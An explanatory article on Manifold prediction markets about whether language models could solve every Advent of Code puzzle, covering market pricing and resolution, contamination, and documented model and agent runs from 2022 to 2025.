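# Manifold markets on whether a language model could solve every Advent of Code puzzle

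## What is Advent of Code, and how does a Manifold question about it work?

Advent of Code is an online series of programming puzzles that Eric Wastl has published every December since 2015. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. Between 2023 and 2025, some of those questions were about whether a large language model (LLM) could solve a whole year of Advent of Code or a long stretch of it. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can write code from a plain-language description. The rules of both sites determine what a model had to do in such a bet and how much people could infer from the bet's price.

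### The puzzles

Wastl describes the event as an Advent calendar of small programming puzzles, solvable in any programming language. A new puzzle opens each day at midnight US Eastern time, starting on 1 December, and the puzzles tend to get harder as the month goes on. Each has a solution that finishes within 15 seconds on ten-year-old hardware.

Advent of Code's *Day 1* puzzle for 2024 is typical. It begins with a story in which the Chief Historian has gone missing and two groups of searchers have drawn up lists of location numbers that disagree. The solver has to pair the smallest number on the left with the smallest on the right, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, then add up the distances within the pairs. In the puzzle's example, the left list is 3, 4, 2, 1, 3, 3 and the right list is 4, 3, 5, 3, 9, 3. The distances are 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 5, so the answer is 11.

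The example is there for practice. The real task uses an input file, in this case two much longer lists, and different participants get different files with different answers. Participants write a program, run it on their own file and type the result into the website, which never sees the program. A correct answer earns a star and opens a second puzzle, usually a twist on the first that uses the same file. In this case, as the solver's notebook *2024 - Day 1* records, part two asks for a "similarity score": multiply each number on the left by the number of times it appears on the right, and add up the results. (For the example lists that makes 31. Each of the three 3s on the left contributes 9, the 4 contributes 4, and the 1 and 2 contribute nothing.)

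Since the site checks only the answer for one input file, a person or a model can earn a star with a program that isn't correct in general. Advent of Code's *Day 12* (2025), the last puzzle of that year, asks how many rectangular regions have room for a given set of oddly shaped presents, which looks like a hard packing problem. One solver's write-up, *AoC 2025 Day 12*, reports that it was enough to check whether each region had more squares than its presents would cover. This shortcut earned the star on the real input, but on the puzzle's own example it gives 3 when the right answer is 2. Each present in the example covers 7 squares, and the third region has 60 squares for seven presents, so the shortcut counts it as a fit even though the presents cannot go in.

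### How many answers make a year

Until 2024 the event ran for 25 days and offered two stars a day, or 50 in all. It required only 49 answers, because the second star of day 25 has no problem attached. In *Advent of Code 2024 day 25*, a chat thread among users of the programming language Kotlin, a newcomer asked to see part two of the final day, and others explained that anyone with the other 49 stars can click a button to receive the fiftieth. In *Advent of Code 2024*, jackpal (2024) counted the same way when testing a language model, scoring it on 25 first parts and 24 second parts.

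In 2025 Wastl cut the event to 12 days because building the puzzles took up so much of his free time. There are now 24 stars, but a complete year takes only 23 answers because the last star is again free. Part two of day 12 in 2025 consisted of placing a star on top of a Christmas tree. The 2026 event, which is under way, is also 12 days long; the deadline in the story of Advent of Code's *Day 1* (2026) is 12 December.

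Advent of Code (2025) lists 21,011 users with both stars for day 12. The last star requires all the others, so these users completed the year. They make up fewer than one in ten of the about 221,500 users who had solved at least the first half of day 1. Another 4,365 had solved the packing puzzle but lacked the final star, presumably because they had skipped something earlier.

The 2025 format change cut the number of answers from 49 to 23, which by itself made solving every puzzle much easier. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each answer right, and its failures are independent, it has about an 8% chance of getting all 49 and a 31% chance of getting all 23. At 99% per answer, the chances are 61% and 79%. A model could therefore solve nearly everything and people who bet on it would still lose. These figures are only a rough guide because real failures aren't independent: they cluster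 on the later, harder days, and a model that fails part one of a puzzle can't attempt part two.

Stars don't depend on speed, since there is no time limit and puzzles from past years stay open. Until 2024, Advent of Code also kept a global leaderboard, which publicly ranked the first 100 people to earn each star. The first got 100 points, the second 99, and so on down to 1 point for the hundredth. In the final table for Advent of Code (2022), the winner, betaveros, had 3,693 points, an average of about 74 for each of the 50 stars, while 640 points were enough for hundredth place overall. A bet on whether a model can *solve* the puzzles does not involve this ranking unless the question's criteria include it.

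### A market on Manifold

Manifold opened in 2021. Its users bet in mana (written Ṁ), a play currency that they cannot convert into cash, and each new account receives Ṁ1,000. Anyone can create a question by writing a title, a closing date and the resolution criteria, which are the conditions under which the market pays out YES or NO. Other users then buy YES or NO shares. When the creator resolves the market by declaring the outcome, each share on the winning side pays Ṁ1 and the rest pay nothing.

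This payout lets people read the price as a probability. If a YES share costs Ṁ0.75, a trader who puts the chance at 90% expects to gain by buying it, and a trader who puts it at 50% expects to gain by buying NO. Buying YES raises the price and buying NO lowers it, so a price of 75% is roughly where the two sides' willingness to bet balances.

Traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side of a bet, because an automated market maker (a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares) will always sell to them. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives the pricing rule. In a market that opens at 50%, the price of YES is the number of NO shares in the pool divided by the total number of shares in it, and each trade must leave the product of the number of YES shares and the number of NO shares unchanged.

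An invented question, "Will an LLM earn every star this year?", has a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, so the price is 100/200, or 50%. A trader then stakes Ṁ50 on YES.

- The market maker turns the Ṁ50 into 50 YES and 50 NO shares, so that for a moment the pool holds 150 of each.
- It hands over enough YES shares to bring the product back to 100 × 100 = 10,000. With 150 NO shares in the pool it must keep 66.7 YES shares, so the trader gets 83.3.
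- The new price is 150/(150 + 66.7), or about 69%.

If the market resolves YES, the trader collects about Ṁ83, a profit of Ṁ33. If it resolves NO, the trader loses the Ṁ50. This single bet moves the probability shown on the site from 50% to 69%. If the pool had held 1,000 shares of each kind, the same bet would have moved it only to about 52%.

### How much a price can tell

In principle, other traders should correct a price that someone has moved away from the right value. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They chose 817 markets that were unrelated to one another and randomly assigned each to a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. This put the first two groups 10 points apart. About three quarters of that gap remained after a week, and 5.6 points remained after 60 days. The bets carried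 no information, so an efficient market should have erased the gap.

Markets with few traders were slower to recover. In markets with fewer traders than the median, 17% of the gap had closed after a week, compared with 33% in the busier markets. The difference narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it agrees with the theoretical model that Rasooly and Rozzi built beforehand. The markets in the experiment had an average of 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bet, and they left out any with fewer than ten. Advent of Code questions could have fewer traders than average. The price of Manifold's 2024 question *Will LLMs solve the first 15 days of Advent of Code?* was 53% when only 12 people had traded on it and 7% when 21 had. Some of that fall may well reflect news, as the puzzles came out and people tried models on them.

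Manifold is more optimistic about small markets. According to its *Calibration* page, prices stop getting better calibrated somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. Calibration means that about 60% of the questions priced at 60% resolve YES. This is useful, but it describes a large set of prices rather than any one of them. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis of resolved markets, found that about 36% of them resolved YES. A site that priced every question at 36% would have been perfectly calibrated overall but wouldn't have helped anyone tell one question from another. The same analysis found that markets with little trading did only slightly better than this constant price would have. Its details deserve some caution because a reader pointed out that it had selected markets using information unavailable at the time of the prediction, and the author agreed to redo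 it.

The person who creates a Manifold market also decides its outcome. James, one of Manifold's founders, listed this among the features that distinguish the site from older prediction markets, which insist on objective criteria. Manifold tells creators that they are free to use their judgment, and its moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Under Manifold's rules, moderators can correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but if there is room for interpretation and the creator's choice is defensible, "even if poorly", it stands. If a creator disappears and the criteria are ambiguous, three moderators can agree on an outcome. Otherwise they cancel the market and return the mana.

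For a question about Advent of Code, this discretion includes deciding whether a model gets one attempt at each puzzle or several, whether a person may add a library import it forgot, who runs the test, and which model they use. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify criteria that turn out to be vague. The guidance also generally excludes questions whose outcome only the creator can know from the site's competitive rankings, unless the creator doesn't trade, gives friends no inside advantage, and can supply evidence of a kind described at the outset. In *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a long-time user complains that small clarifications from a question's author can swing the price enormously. A trader may therefore be betting partly on the model and partly on how the creator will read the rules, and the price does not separate the two.

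### Why people tried models on these puzzles

Much of the vagueness concerns scaffolding, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as extra software around an AI system that helps it with a task. For an Advent of Code puzzle, scaffolding might feed the text to the model, run the code it writes, return any error messages and submit the answer. A person can also do this work by hand. In *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024*, the tester offered to run the model's Python code and pass on the website's replies, but not to help with the reasoning. At the other extreme, the programmer Armin Ronacher gave Anthropic's model Claude a web browser, which it used to read the puzzles and fetch its input file. Claude described the attempt in *Advent of Slop* (2025), a post Ronacher asked it to write. Either setup could count as "an LLM" solving Advent of Code, so the terms of a bet need to specify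 which one is meant.

The other difficulty is contamination, a term *When Words Change the Model* (2025) uses for cases where the task meant to test a model is already in its training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have not settled on a single definition, and it also covers contamination that happens after a model's release. The risk is obvious with Advent of Code because participants post thousands of their programs online. Personal input files protect only against memorised answers, since a memorised program works on anyone's file.

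Haller, Golde and Akbik's *PECC* (2024) tests language models on 392 Advent of Code problems, 49 from each of eight years. Several of the commercial models could reproduce the puzzle for a given year and day, so they had evidently seen it in training. The researchers could not tell whether a correct program came from reasoning or from memory. Scott Logic's *LLMs vs AoC* (2024) tried an OpenAI model on puzzles from six earlier years and gave the same warning about the impressive result, because people discuss these puzzles on many forums.

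New puzzles avoid most of this, because on the morning a puzzle comes out there is no published solution for a model to have learned. Designers of coding tests have come to value that. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) describes how models came to score above 90% on older tests such as HumanEval, how contamination made those scores suspect, and how newer tests use only problems released after a model's training data ends. Models do markedly worse on these newer tests. Advent of Code supplies such problems free every December, with a website that marks the answers. Haller and colleagues also liked that a model has to extract the task from a story before programming, and that checking a single explicit result works for any programming language.

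*Benchmarking Haskell LLM proficiency with AOC puzzles* aims to judge models without relying on advertised scores that companies might have tuned for marketing. Wastl advises people not to use AI on the puzzles. He also doesn't consider whether an AI can solve a puzzle when he designs it, which is convenient for testers because it means nobody has picked the problems to make models look good or to trip them up.

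The puzzles do not stay new for long. Within hours of a puzzle's release, a model with a web browser could in principle look up a solution, whatever its training data contains. A commenter on Manifold's 15-day question also warned against testing too late, because solutions on GitHub, the code-sharing site, might by then be in the training data.

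## What did the markets require, and how did they end?

No Manifold question about a complete year (2023, 2024 or 2025) has been found with both its criteria and its result. The closest is "Will an AI win Advent of Code? (2025)", which appears only as a title and a price of 34% in a list of related questions beside *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, a Manifold market about a competitive programming site. The title doesn't explain whether winning means finishing first in the global ranking, which no longer existed in 2025, or earning every star, and a sensible trader would price those two outcomes very differently.

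For 2023, Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a question by the user umnikos on which day of that year's event would take the longest to solve. It had 11 traders and has resolved, but it isn't about AI. Some people had expected OpenAI's GPT-4 to finish a whole year of puzzles, according to *ChatGPT vs Advent of Code* (2023), a write-up of one person's test of the model.

The one relevant market whose full terms survive covers a shorter stretch, the first 15 days of 2024.

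### The terms of the 15-day question

The Manifold user mattyb asked whether they would be able to solve the first 15 days of the 2024 event "using only LLMs". The market would resolve YES only if the AI solved both parts of every puzzle from 1 to 15 December, which makes 30 answers. Its closing date was 16 December, the day after the last of these puzzles came out.

mattyb would run the test personally. The model had to come up with the substance of each solution itself, and mattyb would give it no help with the algorithm, meaning the method by which the program gets to its answer. If the model made a simple mistake, of the kind that a person who can't code would notice, mattyb would help it with that. mattyb also promised to post every successful prompt and not to bet.

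At least some of this came out of an exchange with a trader called coproduct, who asked whether the model had to succeed on the first prompt or could revise its code. mattyb thought the question was fair, and admitted that someone who had done Advent of Code for several years might "corrupt this with hints". In the same reply, mattyb set out the rule about obvious mistakes, promised to share prompts and not to bet, and said this would go into the description.

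Two other terms appeared in the comments but not in the description. When asked whether the test would use one particular model, mattyb said they would try a few and hoped one would be good at long, wordy problems. When asked how many times a model could try again, mattyb set no limit and said they would keep adjusting small things and retrying instead of marking an answer wrong and moving on.

The second of these, the number of attempts allowed, greatly affects a model's chance of success, but the description left it out. A model that gets each answer right 60% of the time on a single attempt has less than a one in a million chance of getting 30 in a row. With three independent attempts at each answer, its chance rises to 94% per answer and about 14% for all 30. With five attempts, the figures are 99% and 73%.

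Repeated attempts aren't fully independent, though, because a model that has misunderstood a puzzle tends to misunderstand it again. *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024* describes a puzzle that resembled a well-known video game. Both models kept programming a rule from the game that wasn't in the puzzle. Retrying helps much more with slips than with errors like that.

### Where does help begin?

The trader MaxMorehead asked the most searching questions. MaxMorehead wanted to know whether mattyb would show the model its program's output on the examples, how long the prompting would go on, and whether a small but subtle logical error, such as ignoring an edge case (an unusual input that the general method doesn't handle), would count as a simple mistake. mattyb addressed the retries but didn't settle whether ignoring an edge case would count.

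The difficulty shows up in jackpal's records of testing Google's Gemini 1206 on the same puzzles. jackpal graded each answer by how much help the model had needed. The grades for the first 15 days are grouped below, alongside a reading of mattyb's rules.

| What the model needed | Answers | Under mattyb's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the puzzle | 23 | Counts |
| Help with a mistake that was hard to debug | 2 | Unclear |
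| An explanation of how to solve the puzzle | 4 | Does not count |
| More than any hint could supply | 1 | Does not count |

This attempt would have failed on any reading of the rules, but the two unclear answers show how small the difference can be between permitted feedback and a hint. For one of them, the second part of day 11, the program was too slow. Telling the model that its program hasn't finished seems to fall within the rules, since anyone can see that. But jackpal went a little further and asked, "Can you think of a different way of counting the stones?" The question doesn't name an algorithm, but it indicates which part of its approach the model should give up.

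Scott Logic tried the same puzzle with OpenAI's o1-mini, whose first program would have taken days to run. The tester added a general line to the instructions, asking the model to consider clever algorithms and mathematical techniques, and the model produced a solution that ran in under a second. That line would fit any puzzle and looks more like the minor tweaking that mattyb allowed. But a tester only thinks to add it on the right day if they know a faster method exists.

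This is why it matters that mattyb knew the event well. Staying out of the betting removed the financial reason to lean one way, but an experienced solver who is trying hard to be fair will still have a sense of which wrong answers are nearly right. Posting the successful prompts would have been a better safeguard because traders could have looked for hints in them, though they still would not have seen how many other prompts had failed first.

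A generous rule can still be justified. *ChatGPT vs Advent of Code* used fixed prompts, allowed three failures per part, and recorded that GPT-4 could not do day 3 of 2023. A commenter tried the same puzzle with a looser prompt, which told the model to brainstorm and to treat the person only as a go-between with the website. The model solved part one on the third try and part two without trouble, though it finished neither day 7 nor day 10 when the commenter tried those. If a market is about what models *can* do, a rigid prompt can produce a NO that reflects the prompt rather than the model's ability. The other way to avoid hints is to remove the person, as Ronacher did a year later when he had Claude work on the 2025 puzzles on its own.

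The traders' last objection was that late testing risked contamination, and mattyb's description sets no deadline for running the test. A delay wasn't a danger for a model that already existed on 15 December, since its training data was fixed. It was a danger for any newer version, and mattyb had said that the question wasn't about a single product. Unlimited retries also take time, so testing patiently would have made contamination harder to avoid.

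### The price and the missing result

The market's two known prices, 53% with 12 traders and 7% with 21, come from two saved copies of its Manifold page. The newest comments in the earlier copy were written before December and are about o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. One trader had bought NO but switched to YES after trying o1-preview on a range of coding questions.

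The later copy includes comments on the puzzles of days 12, 14 and 15, so it dates from 15 December or later. Neither copy shows when the price moved or how fast.

One commenter on the later copy expected the models to succeed, judging by that year's leaderboard. The leaderboard was poor evidence for this bet because it measured how fast people finished each puzzle, and solving an easy puzzle very quickly doesn't make a model more likely to solve a hard one. (Manifold had a separate market on speed, *Will an AI get a top10 placement*, which at one point stood at 44% with six traders.) Another comment was more relevant, since a single puzzle that no model could solve was enough for a NO. It reported that on day 15, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o had both produced code that gave the same wrong results.

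Moving the price this far would not have taken much money. In a pool the size of the invented example in the previous section, which opened with 100 shares of each kind, staking about Ṁ270 on NO moves the price from 53% to 7%. A new account's starting balance would cover that.

One commenter asked mattyb, "Did you wind up doing this?" No reply appears under the comment, and neither copy shows a resolution, so the market's outcome is unknown, as is whether mattyb ever ran the test.

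The description doesn't cover the case in which nobody runs the test. mattyb could have resolved the market NO because there was no success to point to, or cancelled it and returned the mana. Traders who expected a cancellation had no reason to push the price down, since they would only get their stakes back. The low price of 7% therefore suggests that traders expected NO to pay out, but it doesn't show whether they expected the models to fail or mattyb never to run the test.

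### What "every" does to the odds

Even when clearly worded, a question about solving *every* puzzle is hard to forecast because the answer depends heavily on small differences in ability. The table extends the earlier calculation, which treats the answers as independent, to the 30 answers of mattyb's question, alongside the 49 of a full year under the old format. The first row uses o1-mini's score in Scott Logic's test, which was 19 of the first 22 answers of 2024.

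| Chance per answer | All 30 | All 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 21% | 8% |
| 99% | 74% | 61% |

To have an even chance of solving every puzzle, a model needs a success rate of about 97.7% per answer over 15 days, or 98.6% over the full 25. In mattyb's market, a price of 53% corresponds to a success rate of about 98% per answer, and a price of 7% to about 91.5%. The price could therefore fall from 53% to 7% without traders deciding that the models were bad at these puzzles, as long as they expected two or three misses in 30 answers.

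The weakest assumption here is independence, because failures cluster on the harder days. In jackpal's test, Gemini solved 19 of the 20 answers (95%) in the first ten days with no help. A trader who knew only that score and assumed it would continue would have given Gemini a 60% chance of getting all of the next ten answers, but it got four.

For a given average, uneven difficulty always makes a perfect score less likely. Suppose that 28 of the 30 answers are certain and the other two have a 25% chance each. The average is still 95%, but the chance of a perfect score is 25% of 25%, or about 6%, compared with 21% in the table. A perfect score therefore depends mainly on the few hardest puzzles, which nobody betting on the market has seen on the morning of 1 December.

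Shared causes have the opposite effect. If traders don't know how good a model is, its early successes are also evidence about the later puzzles. Suppose they think it equally likely that the model gets 99% of answers right or 91%. The average is again 95%. A 99% model would get 30 out of 30 right 74% of the time and a 91% model 6% of the time, so the overall chance is about 40%. A trader who raised the 95% average to the 30th power would get about half that.

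The link between the two parts of a day doesn't invalidate the arithmetic if the rate for part two is the chance of success *given* that part one is done. But the link makes a score out of 30 look worse, because one failure can mean two missing answers.

Different models also tend to fail on the same puzzles, which limits what mattyb could gain by trying several. In *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed five of the 30 answers in the 15-day stretch. GPT-4o missed the same five and six others, so adding it to Claude would not have gained mattyb any answers. If the two models' failures had been unrelated, GPT-4o would have been expected to get about three of the five that Claude missed.

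## How many of the puzzles did language models solve each year?

In 2023, language models solved about a third of the Advent of Code puzzles that people tried them on. The best run of 2024 got 37 of that year's 49 answers, and in December 2025 several runs got every answer. The testers gave their models very different amounts of help, so part of the rise comes from differences in testing rather than better models.

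### 2023: about a third

The GPT-4 test described earlier, with its fixed prompts and limit of three failures per part, appeared on the discussion site The Motte as *ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023*. Its author used the API, OpenAI's paid interface for programmers, to ask GPT-4 for a Python program for each puzzle, then ran each program by hand with a 15-minute limit. When an answer was wrong, the author sent a standard reply asking GPT-4 to add debug output (lines that print what the program is doing) to help find the mistake.

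The author cut the story out of each puzzle before pasting it in and corrected trivial syntax errors in GPT-4's code. Even with this help, GPT-4 solved both parts on only two days, 2 and 4. It also solved part one of days 1, 5 and 8, for a total of 7 answers out of 24. The author stopped at day 12, after GPT-4 had failed part one four days in a row, so the score excludes the later, mostly harder half of the event.

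ChatGPT Plus, the paid chat service, did better, finishing days 2, 4, 6 and 9 without hints in videos by Martin Zikmund, a YouTuber who tried the same puzzles. The Motte tester thought the service had an advantage because it could open the input file, run its code and try again more often. Johannes Sandström's 2024 thesis, which Scott Logic cites, tested several models on the 2023 puzzles, and GPT-4 did best, with 32%.

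By the Motte author's count, GPT-3.5 finished three days on its own in 2022, while the newer GPT-4 finished only two in 2023. GPT-4 never debugged its code, even when asked to. Instead, it rewrote whole functions or the entire program from scratch.

### 2024: three quarters at best

The same author ran the test again a year later, with a looser prompt borrowed from a reader of the first write-up. In *LLMs do Advent of Code 2024*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 15 days and GPT-4o finished 11, not counting day 25. This time GPT-4o did debug on day 5, where it added print statements to its program and eventually found the error.

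The table compares these two runs with two others from that December. The Gemini run is the same one whose first 15 days were graded in the previous section.

| Model | What the tester did | First 11 days | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ran its code, passed on the results, showed it the input | 22 of 22 | 37 of 49 |
| GPT-4o | Ran its code and passed on the results | 16 of 22 | 30 of 49 |
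| Gemini 1206 | Ran its code (only answers that needed no help count here) | 20 of 22 | 29 of 49 |
| o1-mini | Asked for a program, with no feedback | 19 of 22 | Not tested |

The differences in the last column partly reflect how each tester kept score. Counting the 8 answers Gemini got after its tester helped it debug would bring it level with Claude at 37. Gemini needed an explanation of the method for 7 more and never solved the remaining 5. Its score of 29 is slightly generous because it includes day 23, where Gemini's first code was buggy and it succeeded after the tester changed the standing instructions to recommend a library of ready-made graph routines.

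Scott Logic's test of o1-mini allowed much less feedback. A script sent the model each puzzle, told it to return only JavaScript code, ran the code and compared the result with the right answer. The model failed part two of day 6 and both parts of day 9. Its 19 correct answers apparently include one for day 11 that it found only after the tester added a line about clever algorithms to the prompt, so counting only first attempts would give 18.

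This explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than o1-mini over the same 11 days, even though OpenAI had trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering and Claude had no such training. Claude could see what its programs did and correct them. When Scott Logic gave the same prompt to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1-mini, o1-mini clearly did best. That comparison is better evidence of what reasoning adds, because only the model changed. The evidence is mixed, however. Zikmund used the larger o1 on some of the 2024 puzzles, and the Motte author saw no difference (one commenter found this very hard to believe). Scott Logic's comparison also ends at day 11, just before the puzzles on which Claude began to fail.

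Access to the input file mattered most on day 17. Part two gives each participant a program written in an invented machine language and asks for a starting value that makes the program print a copy of itself, so the solver has to work out what that particular program does. Claude had access to the file, which GPT-4o did not, and identified that the program kept dividing a number by 8 and printing one digit per round, but Claude reached its length limit before it found an answer. This impressed the author more than anything a language model had done since ChatGPT first appeared.

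A harsher test on 26 December gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet no feedback. Each model received both parts of a puzzle together and had to return one script that printed the answers within 300 seconds. Many scripts ran out of time and some crashed, faults that a model can often fix when told about them. The tester, who had done the puzzles without AI, beat all three models, but they could not have scored higher than the tester, whose own answers served as the answer key.

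The 2024 puzzles may have been easier than the 2023 ones. The Motte author thought so, and pointed out that the global leaderboard filled in under ten minutes on 13 days in 2024, compared with 6 in 2023. However, AI users competing for places could also have shortened those times.

After the first 15 days, the models continued to fail on many of the same puzzles. Claude got 37 answers, including every one that GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini got without help. ChatGPT Plus solved one that Claude did not, the second part of day 22. None of these models got the remaining 11 answers, on days 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 20, 21 and 24, unless a person explained the method.

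### A tree without a picture, and a game with the wrong rules

In the puzzle for Day 14 of 2024, robots move around a grid. Part two is to find the first moment when they form a picture of a Christmas tree, but the puzzle doesn't show or describe the tree. The robots' movement is easy to program, but the program also has to detect the tree, which could be drawn in pixels in many ways.

One commenter on the Motte post solved it by looking for a feature that almost any picture would have. At each step, the program counts the robots that have another robot on both sides of them in a straight line. The count is low when the robots are scattered at random and high when they form an outline or a filled-in shape. The program runs 10,000 steps and reports the one with the highest count, so it doesn't need a description of the tree.

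Neither Claude nor GPT-4o came up with a measure of this kind. The author considered the puzzle essentially impossible for a model on its own but still scored it as a failure, because people had the same instructions and a model could have picked out likely steps and asked the tester to look at them. Gemini didn't find a measure either until its tester told it to count adjacent robots and report the step with the most. It then wrote a program that worked, so it had lacked only the idea, but mattyb's rules didn't allow that kind of help.

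The models failed Day 15 for almost the opposite reason, because they didn't follow clear instructions. A robot pushes boxes around a warehouse, much as the player does in the video game Sokoban. Sokoban's player can push only one box at a time, but the robot can push any number in a row. If it moves towards two adjacent boxes with a free space behind them, the robot and both boxes shift by one place. Under Sokoban's rule, nothing would move. The robot follows a long list of moves, so a single push that wrongly fails puts it in the wrong place for all the later ones.

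Claude and GPT-4o both kept programming the one-box rule. That would explain why their code gave the same wrong results that day, as a commenter on mattyb's market noticed. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake on day 7 of 2023, when it kept writing programs for poker although the puzzle ranks hands of cards differently. According to the author, the model had seen so many examples of poker in training that it could not handle a similar game.

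The familiar game plausibly made day 15 harder, but it wasn't the only difficulty. Gemini solved part one when its tester told it to check and move the boxes recursively, so that each box moves only if the next one can. Part two makes the boxes wide, and a wide box can push two others at once, each of which may push more. Gemini could not keep track of them, and none of its tester's prompts led it to a correct program.

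### 2025: complete runs

By the end of 2025, testers no longer had to carry code and error messages back and forth, because coding agents did it for them. Willison (2026) defines a coding agent as a system in which a language model writes code, runs it, inspects the results and tries again. Anthropic's is called Claude Code. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison credits two models released in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, with making these agents, which had often made mistakes, reliable enough for daily use.

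For the run mentioned earlier, Armin Ronacher had Claude Code work in a browser signed in to his account. He reactivated it on most days, and when he had no time, it did several days' puzzles in one session. According to the post that Claude wrote for him, Claude solved both parts of every puzzle and wrote all the code. That makes all 23 answers, and so presumably all 24 stars, though the post gives no count.

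Claude wrote this account from the saved code and its history, with no memory of the earlier conversations, and Ronacher's prompt had already told it that it solved the event by itself. The main claim therefore rests on Ronacher, who set up the run and was in a position to know. Neither he nor the post gives the number of wrong answers that came before the right ones, so the run can't be compared with a test that allows one attempt. Ronacher asked Claude to make its programs faster, but only after it had finished all 12 days, so this doesn't count as help. For example, Claude's first program for day 12 did a full search for ways to pack the presents, and Claude switched to the area shortcut later, for speed.

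Three Google agents also solved every puzzle by the end of December. Gemini CLI, running the Gemini 3 Flash model, took 13 minutes with one simple prompt that explained the contest rules. Antigravity and Jules took 32 and 40 minutes, but a person had to encourage them to continue. Solutions were online by then, so these runs are weaker evidence than attempts on the morning of release.

Not every agent got through. *Using Claude Code to solve Advent of Code 2025* describes a run in which Claude Code followed a written list of steps, submitted its own answers and corrected itself when the website rejected them. Its author reports 20 successes out of 22 on days 2 to 12. One of the two failures was the free last star, so the real score is 20 out of 21. The one answer it missed was part two of day 9. (The author calls this a disk defragmentation problem, which sounds like day 9 of 2024, so the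 explanation given for the failure may not be worth much.)

Claude Code got stuck on the same puzzle in a test by an employee of the software company Anaconda, who solved each puzzle alone and then gave it to the agent without guidance. On the first six days, Claude Code took an average of 90 seconds, compared with an hour for the employee. On day 9 it tried several methods that were all too slow, apologised, and asked whether to keep going. From day 10 onward it was ahead of the employee again.

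In part two of day 9, a list of points outlines a shape on a floor of billions of tiles. The task is to find the largest rectangle that fits inside the shape and has two of the points as opposite corners. A program that checks the tiles one by one will not finish. In Ronacher's run, Claude worked with the points instead. About 1,000 points make about 500,000 pairs of corners, and checking each of those rectangles against every point takes about 500 million checks, which is slow but feasible. The Anaconda employee had used a geometry library.

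It is unclear whether Claude Code failed at that puzzle or merely stopped. Answering "yes, keep going" would have given it no hint about the geometry, and two of Google's agents needed similar encouragement to finish. A bet that forbids hints but allows retries would presumably permit that reply, but a bet on a model working unattended would not.

The choice of agent software can also change a score. Logic's *Codex is a Slytherin, Claude is a Hufflepuff* reports that OpenAI's Codex solved 11 of 12 Advent of Code problems in its own tool and all 12 through Droid, another company's software. A difference of one problem could easily be chance.

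### Would any of these runs have met the criteria?

"Unaided" could mean that the model gets no hints from people or, much more strictly, that it also gets no software to run its code. The table shows whether the best documented run of each year was unaided in each sense.

| Year | Best run | Every puzzle, model alone | Every puzzle, light scaffolding and no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ChatGPT Plus: 4 full days of the first 12 | No | No |
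| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 37 of 49 answers | No | No |
| 2025 | Claude Code and Gemini CLI: all 23 answers | Not shown | Yes |

The wording would have made no difference in 2023 and 2024, because no run came close on either reading. Claude completed days 1 to 11 of 2024 but none of days 12 to 15, so it would also have failed the terms of mattyb's shorter bet. The wording decides the outcome for 2025, because both complete runs depended on an agent that could execute code and react to errors, and no documented run shows a model getting all 23 answers without one.

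The shorter format makes the improvement between 2024 and 2025 look larger than it was. If the 2024 event had ended after 12 days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had 23 of 24 answers, missing only part two of day 12. But a 12-day event probably gets hard sooner. Two agents failed to solve part two of day 9 in 2025, while day 9 of 2024 was easy enough for Claude to solve with a very inefficient program.

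Tests of newer models on old puzzles can't settle what a model alone would have done. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Performance on Advent of Code 2024 Puzzles* (2025) tested a model whose training data runs to January 2025, after the puzzles and their solutions were published, and warns that the model may have memorised some of them. In many programming languages, the model solved at least one puzzle only on the fifth turn of the conversation, so the five-turn limit probably lowered its score.

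*aoc 2025 llm benchmark python* reports that ten models all solved the first five days of the 2025 puzzles at the first attempt. Those are the easy days, and the tests date from early 2026. *Benchmarking Haskell LLM proficiency with AOC puzzles* describes a similar test from February 2026. It acknowledges that the solutions might have been in the training data by then, but says its author remembered getting similar results in December.

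The 2026 event is a cleaner test, though nobody seems to have published a model's results on it yet. Even the models of 2023 could probably have solved its first puzzle, which is to multiply together the three most common numbers in a list. The last puzzle comes out on 12 December, so no model can solve the whole year's set before then.

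## Why did AI on the leaderboard cause a dispute, and what did Wastl change?

Language models started winning individual Advent of Code puzzles three years before any model completed a whole year's set. The early puzzles are easy enough for a weak model, and a program can fetch a puzzle and answer it while a person is still reading. The global leaderboard had only 100 places for each star, so every AI entry moved the people below it down a place and pushed somebody off the list. This did no harm to people who solved the puzzles at their own pace.

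### A first place for GPT-3

The best-documented early case is from December 2022 and used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. In *Advent of Code, by GPT-3*, the programmer max-sixty reports placing first on part one of day 4 with a program that used GPT-3 to write the code. An earlier version of the program had come second on part one of day 3.

The user starts max-sixty's program with a single command that specifies the day. A separate tool, aoc-cli, holds the user's Advent of Code login cookie and downloads the puzzle input. The program then requests code from GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface, and aoc-cli submits the answer. By default, the program makes 200 runs and continues after submitting an answer unless the user tells it to stop. GPT-3 can write different code each time, so repeated runs give it more chances to produce a correct program.

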